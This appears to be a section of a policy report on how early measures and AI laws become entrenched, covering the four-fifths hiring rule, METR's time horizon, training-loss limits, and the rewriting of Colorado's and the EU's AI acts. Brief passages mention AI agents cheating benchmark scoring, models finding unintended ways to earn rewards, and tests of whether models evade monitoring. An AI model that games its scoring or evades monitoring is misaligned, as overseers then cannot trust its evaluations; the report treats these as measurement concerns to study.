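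The first contracts could therefore have a lasting influence. An auditor who has built a method for one company will want to sell it to the next, and a later law on audits would probably start from whatever auditors already do. The "minimum internal standards" due in January could also spread this way. Since the accord is voluntary, the six could still easily improve all of this in 2027, before other rules depend on it.

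The government has also arranged to examine models before their release, under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026. The framework for these reviews was nearly final in late July, but Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, found it unclear what would count as a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. The White House went through the framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, reports that companies can submit a model for testing up to 30 days before release, and that the threshold for which models are covered is classified.

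The administration still had not published the framework by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published by Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the framework a de facto licensing system. He asks which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments for testing.

Developers may soon plan their releases around the 30-day period, which would make it hard to change even if nobody ever explained why it should be 30 days. The classified federal threshold is unlikely to spread as 10^26 did, because state legislatures can't copy a number they haven't seen. But outside researchers can't check it as they could check 10^26, so only people who have seen it could notice if it is wrong.

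## Three measures used to judge AI systems

The auditors whom AI companies are now hiring will need a measure and a passing threshold. Measures involve early choices of their own, and the three discussed here are at very different stages. Since 1978, employers have used the four-fifths rule to check hiring methods for bias. In March 2025, METR introduced its time horizon, which rates AI models by the length of task they can complete. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a basis for shared limits on AI development.

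### The four-fifths rule in hiring

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment. One form of it is *disparate impact*, in which a practice that looks neutral falls more harshly on one group, whether or not anyone intended that. Officials therefore need a way to tell from hiring figures which employers to investigate. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which rely on a simple ratio:

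impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

If an employer hires 50 percent of the men who apply and 30 percent of the women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The employer then has to show that its selection method is related to the job.

The 80 percent figure came from California, where a panel of specialists drew up testing guidelines for a state agency in the early 1970s. According to one later account, the panel discussed the threshold and chose 80 percent as a compromise between members who wanted 70 and members who wanted 90, not because evidence supported that number. Some members would also have preferred a statistical test, but the agency's field staff could not be expected to run one.

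The weakness of the ratio is that it takes no account of how many people applied. Here are two invented employers:

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) |
| Women hired | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4,200 of 10,000 (42%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Result under the four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| How often chance alone would produce a gap this large | About 65% of the time | Almost never |

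The small firm would have passed if it had hired one more woman. The large firm passes, although it would have hired 800 more women if it had hired them at the same rate as men.

The result also depends on whether one compares acceptance rates or rejection rates. Suppose a screening program accepts 98 percent of one group and 90 percent of another. The impact ratio is 0.92, which passes comfortably, but the program rejects people in the second group five times as often.

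The federal guidelines address the problem of sample size. Under them, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. The agencies called the four-fifths figure a rule of thumb, and courts often also consider statistical significance.

Software developers copied the number more readily than the qualifications, and as with the *Santa Clara* headnote, more people have read the short version than the text that qualifies it. IBM's AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit for finding bias in AI models, has presented ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair. Aequitas, a similar tool from the University of Chicago, uses 80 percent as a default. People apply these tools to lending and criminal justice as well as hiring, although the federal agencies chose the figure only for employment.

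New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, uses the ratio without the pass mark. Employers who rely heavily on software to choose whom to hire or promote must get an independent audit of it each year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the software gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

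Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on a low ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software without breaking this law. The summary must also state how many people were in each group, so readers can check whether chance might explain a gap. But 0.8 is the only widely known threshold, and many readers will probably apply it anyway.

### The rule's uncertain federal status

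The Trump administration is trying to remove the federal source of the four-fifths rule. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretations of Title VII, including the guidelines, are unconstitutional. According to Mondaq, the office objected in particular to the guidelines' requirement of formal studies to justify a selection method, saying that such studies "radically deviate" from what the statute requires. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that former EEOC officials published a detailed rebuttal on 1 July.

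The opinion does not have the force of law, and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns employers that workers can still sue them over disparate impact. The guidelines also remain in the Code of Federal Regulations for now. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive portions of them in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC has said this would not change how the other agencies apply the guidelines.

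Even a complete repeal would leave much of the practice in place. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* adds that some state laws may still require the data. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, not a theory of liability, so employers can use it whatever happens to the guidelines. New York's audits are required by a city law, and fairness software does not depend on any law.

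None of this shows that four-fifths is the right threshold. Replacing it with a significance test would be technically easy, since a computer can run one almost instantly. But a significance test alone would also mislead, because with enough applicants it flags differences too small to matter. A better convention would report the ratio, the size of each group and the range of results that chance could explain. A New York audit already contains most of the information needed for this.

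### METR's time horizon

METR's measure gives AI progress a unit that anyone can understand, the working time of a human expert. The method has three steps, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring.
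3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The *50% time horizon* is the length of task at which the curve passes through 50 percent.

The time horizon therefore measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people.

The curve is a logistic one, which can be written as:

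chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the curve gives these predictions:

| Time a human needs | Model's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1.2 minutes | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
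| 8 hours | 20% |

In this example the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a hundredth of it. A flatter curve widens the gap. In February 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes, almost fourteen times its 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. A journalist could truthfully report that the model managed nearly two days' work or only an hour's, depending on which horizon they used.

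There are sound statistical reasons for choosing 50 percent. A set of tasks provides the most information near the middle of the curve, where the model solves some and fails others. METR explains that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short. A few broken tasks could then change the result. METR also finds similar trends at 50 and 80 percent, so the choice matters little for judging the pace of progress.

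The 50% success rate matters to anyone deciding what to delegate, because few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. That rate is an average, and a model's reliability can vary widely between tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

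### Who relies on the time horizon, and how sturdy it is

METR's chart of time horizons spread very quickly, though no law required anyone to use it. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of research on AI capabilities and risks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called the underlying benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The article criticizes the chart but says Transformer regularly cites it too.

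Such readers mostly want to know how fast the horizon is growing, and the estimate of that growth holds up well. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often comes from a few people or an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added this uncertainty to the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable, rising by 28 to 47 percent when the calculation took account of people's failed attempts.

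However, a doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

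More seriously, people treat the horizon as a forecast of ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts a general capability score into a time horizon that METR never measured. But METR also warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work. They come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and agents do noticeably worse when people judge the whole result.

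### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks. In January Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, after METR had corrected a mistake in its calculations. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Because METR had so few long tasks that the model still failed, it could not tell whether the model could do most of a day's work or more than a week's.

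In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Reliable measurements above that length would require longer tasks, which people would also have to complete. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if every expert finished. By the time the results were ready, those tasks might also be too short to measure the newest models.

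METR did add much longer tasks in November 2026, along with more open-ended ones. In the accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also "getting harder to measure". The open-ended tasks show another reason why. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

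No program can score such work, so people have to judge it, which is slow, and they may disagree. These abilities matter most for a threshold on automated AI research like Anthropic's, because a system that writes code well but chooses poor experiments would speed up research less. Automatic scoring covers the part of the job that is easiest to check, and the part it leaves out becomes more important as models improve.

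### What a single score hides

Time horizons describe the hardest tasks a model can manage. Safety rules often focus more on failures on easy tasks, and an average score can hide how a model fails. Suppose two models each answer 97 of 100 easy questions correctly on a single try. The first always fails the same three questions, while the second has a 3 percent chance of failing any question each time it is asked. If testers ask every question five times, the first model answers 97 questions correctly all five times. The second would be expected to do so for only about 86, because 0.97^5 is about 0.86.

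The difference may not matter much for a chatbot whose user can spot a silly answer, but an agent that works alone needs consistency. If a job had 20 steps and the second model got each one right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete the job correctly only 54 percent of the time.

The average also doesn't show where the mistakes are. If most of a model's errors came from misreading images, a company that uses AI to read contracts and one that uses it to read X-rays would learn little from the same overall score.

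Testers could report consistency alongside the average by repeating some runs, and METR already runs each of its tasks six times.

### How training loss works

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers track how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of its training. This measure does not depend on anyone writing test questions. Developers would agree on common limits based on this and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone.

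Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how a model's *loss* is calculated. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, but only the probability of the actual next word, "chocolate", is used. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities for all the words in a text.

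Suppose a model gave the correct word a probability of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 in three places. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss is about 0.77. *Perplexity* expresses the same thing on another scale:

perplexity = e^loss

The perplexity here is about 2.15, so the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, but no model can reach that on real text, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable.

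OpenAI measures loss on some of its own computer code that it keeps out of the training data. The first two columns below come from Pachocki's figures, as reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The other columns follow from the formula.

| What OpenAI associates with the level | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
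|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| Models begin to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| The next expected jump in abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% |

Small differences in loss can therefore correspond to large differences in what a model can do. Loss has also been falling faster recently. Using the 13 models in OpenAI's data, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then.

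Loss has two advantages as a measure. Models do not run out of text to predict the way they run out of test questions. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which the 10^26 compute threshold misses.

Pachocki acknowledged that companies' figures are hard to compare, that loss is remote from tests a company could act on, that it misses progress made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. The remoteness from practical tests makes it hard to choose a limit. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI could link the figure of 0.76 to mathematical discoveries only after its models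 had made them.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and explaining why he would not base a limit on it alone. He considers loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not reflect *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. This stage teaches models to work through hard problems in science and programming.

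His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports each model's loss alongside its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

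GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but is less capable than o3. If developers had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, they would have had to hold back GPT-4.5 but could have released the stronger o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

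Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would respond to a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), he argues that a company could shift its loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns mainly by pursuing rewards may find ways to earn them that its developers did not intend.

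In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss, using 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. On these figures, a limit would remove about half the growth in capability. That is probably the most it could remove, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would work harder on everything else. Ivanov cautions that the result may not hold for the leading companies' private models.

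The AI Futures Project still favours a limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) accept that companies could game the limit, and they give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct answers a probability of zero. They think competent auditors would catch such a blatant trick but would find subtler ones harder to identify.

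Larsen and colleagues worry more that, while a limit is in force, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit were relaxed or broken. They would prefer to restrict research on those methods as well, but argue that a first agreement, even an incomplete one, would give companies something to improve.

Kaplan would instead combine a capability score taken after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests placing outside auditors inside companies. His figures strongly support the capability score, since it would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. But the score would run into the same problems METR has had, because it depends on benchmarks that models eventually outgrow. Loss is a less complete measure but harder for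 models to outgrow, so using both would work better than using either alone.

### Choosing the units before anyone depends on them

Each company currently measures loss on its own private code, so an outsider can compare the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves but not their heights. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 50 tokens, its average loss is 2.0. If the other uses 40 longer tokens, its average is 2.5, so it looks worse even though its predictions are just as good. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its method of dividing text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted the early part of its curve.

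These problems have known solutions. Ivanov adjusted for the differences in tokens, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a common test set. It would be best to build one before anyone sets a limit. If each company committed to a limit measured on its own code, switching to a shared test later would mean renegotiating every limit, and each company would have a reason to prefer the conversion that gave it the loosest one.

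The proposal could also plausibly become official practice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has linked it to the safety standards that companies promised under their September accord with President Trump, the first of which are due in January. So far the limit exists only in an essay, so it is still very easy to change.

### What keeps a measure in use, and what retires one

People value an old measure partly because it lets them compare this year with last year. A new version breaks the series unless someone remeasures the old models, which is not always possible. When METR revised its tasks and software in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software that runs them, and some were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. METR kept the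 earlier estimates on its website as a separate series next to the new ones.

METR could make that change by itself. It owns the tasks, publishes a list of its corrections, and needs no permission to replace a bad estimate. Nobody has similar control over the four-fifths rule. The EEOC can withdraw its interpretation, but each software developer would still have to change its own default, and New York City would have to amend its rules. A convention becomes harder to change when other people build tools around it, and harder still when lawmakers write it into a rule, because then even people who know a better measure have to keep calculating the old one.

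Measures do get retired when their errors become too obvious to ignore and an influential user can stop using them. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, is one example. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a repaired version of an earlier benchmark, after human programmers had removed unclear or unfair problems. Companies then used it for a year and a half to advertise their models' coding skills.

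In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting the score. It had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored only about 84 percent. The leading models were already near 80, so the score could measure little further improvement in skill.

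OpenAI also found *contamination*, meaning that the test material had got into models' training data. The problems came from public software projects, and some models could reproduce the original programmers' solutions from memory. A model could therefore score higher just because it had seen more of the answers.

The human reviewers in 2024 had missed many of the faults, which became visible only once models were good enough to fail mainly on the broken problems. No law cited SWE-bench Verified, so OpenAI could drop it with a blog post and recommend a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. If a statute had defined a dangerous coding model as one that scored 80 percent on the old test, regulators would have had to keep using that test until a legislature changed the law.

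## AI laws that were rewritten soon after they passed

Colorado and the European Union each adopted a broad AI law in 2024 and rewrote it in 2026, before its main duties took effect. Both cases seem to count against the idea that early decisions become locked in, especially since laws should be harder to abandon than benchmarks.

### How Colorado replaced its 2024 act

Colorado's legislators passed the first version of their AI law quickly. The sponsors introduced the bill on 10 April 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Colorado Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), and Governor Jared Polis signed it 37 days later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was meant to prevent *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or impact from the use of an AI system. It covered *consequential decisions*, such as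 whether someone gets a job, a loan or a home.

Colorado's House passed the AI bill by 41 votes to 22 and its Senate by 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor Polis signed it but worried that it would stifle innovation. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that he told industry leaders and others to use the time before it took effect to "fine tune the provisions". The duties were to start on 1 February 2026, which gave them more than 20 months.

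Attempts to amend the act in the 2025 session failed, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators then postponed its start date to 30 June 2026, and Polis convened a work group in the autumn to propose a replacement. In April 2026 xAI filed the lawsuit described earlier, and the US Justice Department joined it. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the act, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026). The attorney general had confirmed he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* (2026).

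The replacement passed even faster than the original. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 1 May, both chambers had voted on it by 9 May and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law applies from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

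The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removes most of the duties that would have made companies look for discrimination themselves.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Take reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks | No separate duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management | Run a programme that is reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as NIST's | None |
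| Impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change | None |
| Reporting to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Notice that AI plays a part in a decision | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explaining an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, the AI's contribution, and the type and source of the data | The decision and the AI's role, within 30 days; more about the system and data on request |
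| Correcting personal data | Yes | Yes, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Yes, unless it is obvious | None |

Under the new act, a woman who is turned down for a job can learn that software ranked her, correct an error in her record and ask for a person to review the decision. She is unlikely to find out whether the software ranks women lower on average, because that would show only in the results of many applicants. The yearly assessments were supposed to check for such patterns.

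Parts of the new act are stricter than the 2024 act. A company whose own use of the technology breaks discrimination law generally cannot use a contract to make its supplier or customer pay the damages. A human reviewer must be trained, consider the underlying evidence and have the authority to overturn the decision. By January 2027, the attorney general must write rules on explanations and human review, whereas the earlier act made rule-writing optional.

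As before, only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026). Under the 2024 act, a company could defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the problem and was following a recognized risk framework. The new act usually gives a company 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general sends a notice, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

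That grace period expires on 1 January 2030. The clause that ends it also ends the attorney general's yearly report on enforcement, which starts in January 2028. Legislators will receive only two reports, although the text calls for one "every year thereafter". Ending the grace period makes sense once companies have had time to adjust, but the act gives no reason for ending the reports, so their expiry may be a drafting slip.

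### What Colorado kept

The new act keeps the term "consequential decision" and the distinction between *developers*, who make a system, and *deployers*, who use it. It covers seven of the original eight areas of life, omitting legal services.

Colorado's 2026 act dropped the definition of AI used in the 2024 act. The old definition closely followed the OECD's revised wording, in which a system "infers" how to generate its outputs. The 2026 act instead regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce something that helps someone make a decision about a person. The technology doesn't have to infer anything, so the act could cover a simple points formula for loan applicants that the old definition might have missed. Colorado seems to have given up a widely shared definition with little difficulty, probably because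 few other state rules depended on it.

The drafters also carried over a list of exempt everyday tools, such as calculators, databases, firewalls and spell-checkers. All 14 items on the new list come from the old one. In the 2024 act, the exemption did not apply to a tool that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Since the act regulated only systems that played such a part, the list made no practical difference. The 2026 act drops that condition, so a company could now argue that its tenant-scoring program is exempt because it is just a calculator or a database. A court might well reject that argument, but under the 2024 act it would have failed automatically.

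### Who wanted the change in Colorado

The pressure to rewrite the law came mainly from business, the governor and later the federal government. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, urged Polis to veto the bill in 2024. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) describes years of negotiation between people who wanted stronger consumer protection and people worried about cost. It also reports industry fears that technology companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. By 2026 even Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, called the first one "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The replacement had support from both parties.

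The 2024 act never took effect, so none of them could point to experience with it. They had forecasts of its cost, but nobody could measure how much discrimination the assessments would have uncovered. Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado’s restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* cites an estimate that a similar California measure for larger businesses would cost each company about $20,000 in the first year.

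The main objections in 2026 were also much the same as those Polis and the industry had raised in May 2024. The record therefore suggests that sustained pressure mattered more than new evidence, though the critics may still have been right about the cost. The court order came four days before legislators introduced the new bill, but the work group had started months earlier, so the lawsuit probably affected the bill's timing more than its content.

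### Why the EU's technical standards were late

The EU's AI Act puts some of its heaviest duties on the makers of *high-risk* systems, who have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. High-risk systems include AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and education, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices.

The act states these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to *harmonised standards*. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each finished standard against the act and lists it in the EU's Official Journal if satisfied. A company that follows a listed standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities assume it complies with the duties the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must work out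 for itself what the law requires and persuade the authorities that it is right.

The Commission requested the standards from two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. The final act came out 14 months later, so the committee started work before it knew what the law would require. According to a timetable from the Council of the European Union, the standards were first due in April 2025, and the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the first high-risk duties were to start. The two bodies expected to deliver in the second half of that year.

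In a newsletter, Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee. Some of the act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work for the committee to copy.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that they could skip the final vote on a standard if an earlier round of consultation went well. They will deal with any comments from that consultation in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Companies may therefore build their compliance systems around a first version with known faults. The two bodies call the shortcut "exceptional and temporary" and promise to start on the next version immediately, but that version will help only if companies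 can afford to switch to it.

An important standard on how companies manage quality took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

### What the digital omnibus changed

The European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) put them into law on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems would have started.

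| Rule | Old start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

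The omnibus also weakened a duty that was already in force. From February 2025, companies that make or use AI had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Now they only have to "take measures to support" that understanding and need not guarantee any particular level. An online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, overlooks this change when it says that nothing already in force was rolled back.

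The omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a feature designed only for convenience or efficiency is less likely to count as high-risk. It also moved most of the rules on AI in machinery into the EU's separate machinery law. Enforcement became more centralized, because the Commission's AI Office gained wider powers to inspect and fine companies over AI systems built on their own general-purpose models and over AI in the largest online platforms.

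The EU kept far more of its original design than Colorado did. Its definition of AI and its risk levels are unchanged, and most high-risk systems will eventually face the original basic requirements. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that the duties on general-purpose models also continue.

### Whether the delay was justified

The legislators mainly argue that the rules would have taken effect before companies had the means to follow them. Without standards, each company would have had to guess what counted as adequate risk management, and authorities in 27 countries might have judged the guesses differently. A company that guessed wrong could have paid for compliance twice. Several countries had also been slow to set up the authorities meant to enforce the rules.

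But companies could have complied without standards, at greater cost and with less certainty. People whose job applications go through these systems must now wait another 16 months for protection. The new dates are also fixed, so if the remaining standards are still missing in December 2027, legislators will again have to choose between delaying the law and applying it without them. The standards bodies now know that missing a deadline can delay the law.

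Delaying the start of the rules from August 2026 to December 2027 also gives companies 16 more months to launch high-risk systems that may never have to comply. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. If a company has sold even one unit before the rules start, it can keep selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

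The late standards justified postponing the duties, but not extending this exemption. Legislators could have kept August 2026 as the cut-off, so that anything launched later would have to comply once the rules began.

The EU had better evidence for its changes than Colorado did. The standards were late, which anyone could check and nobody had known for certain in 2024. The new bans also responded to a recent development, the spread of "nudification" apps. The evidence for weakening the duty to train staff is thinner. The regulation refers to "experience shared by stakeholders" and to data on costs, especially for small companies, but gives no figures. These reasons come from the legislators themselves, who are unlikely to mention lobbying, so they can't show how much lobbying influenced the changes.

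### How federal preemption could block state corrections

Colorado could rewrite its act because states still have authority over AI. Congress can remove that authority through *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. The Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft that also contains the 10^26 threshold, would ban state laws on model development for three years. It would most directly affect laws like California's SB 53. The ban probably wouldn't apply to much of Colorado's act, which mainly concerns how businesses use AI to make decisions.

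Suppose California's first review of SB 53 finds the law's threshold too high. Under such a ban on amendments, the legislature might have to wait three years to lower it. Meanwhile, as algorithms improved, increasingly capable models could fall below the threshold.

Supporters of preemption answer that one national rule is easier to correct than fifty, because a correction would take one vote in Congress and companies would have to adjust only once. Polis made a related argument when he signed the 2024 act, writing that federal rules could limit "varied compliance burdens on innovators". He later supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. The spread of the 10^26 threshold strengthens the case for preemption, since a state that corrects a shared rule by itself loses the benefit of having the same rule as other states.

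Suppose ten states have the same faulty rule, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of fixing it within three years. The chance that at least one state fixes it is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. The chance that all ten do is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If the rule were national and Congress had the same 30 percent chance of fixing it, there would be a 30 percent chance that it was fixed everywhere, and otherwise it would stay faulty everywhere.

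On average, the same share of states ends up with a better rule whether there is one national rule or each state writes its own. A national rule is better if the solution is already known and the hard part is getting everyone to adopt it. If nobody yet knows the solution, it helps to have several legislatures trying, because the others can copy the first to succeed. Early AI regulation looks more like the second situation. Congress may also be less likely than the states to find a better rule. It has kept its 2020 definition of AI for the three years since the OECD revised the wording, while Colorado passed two complete laws in two years.

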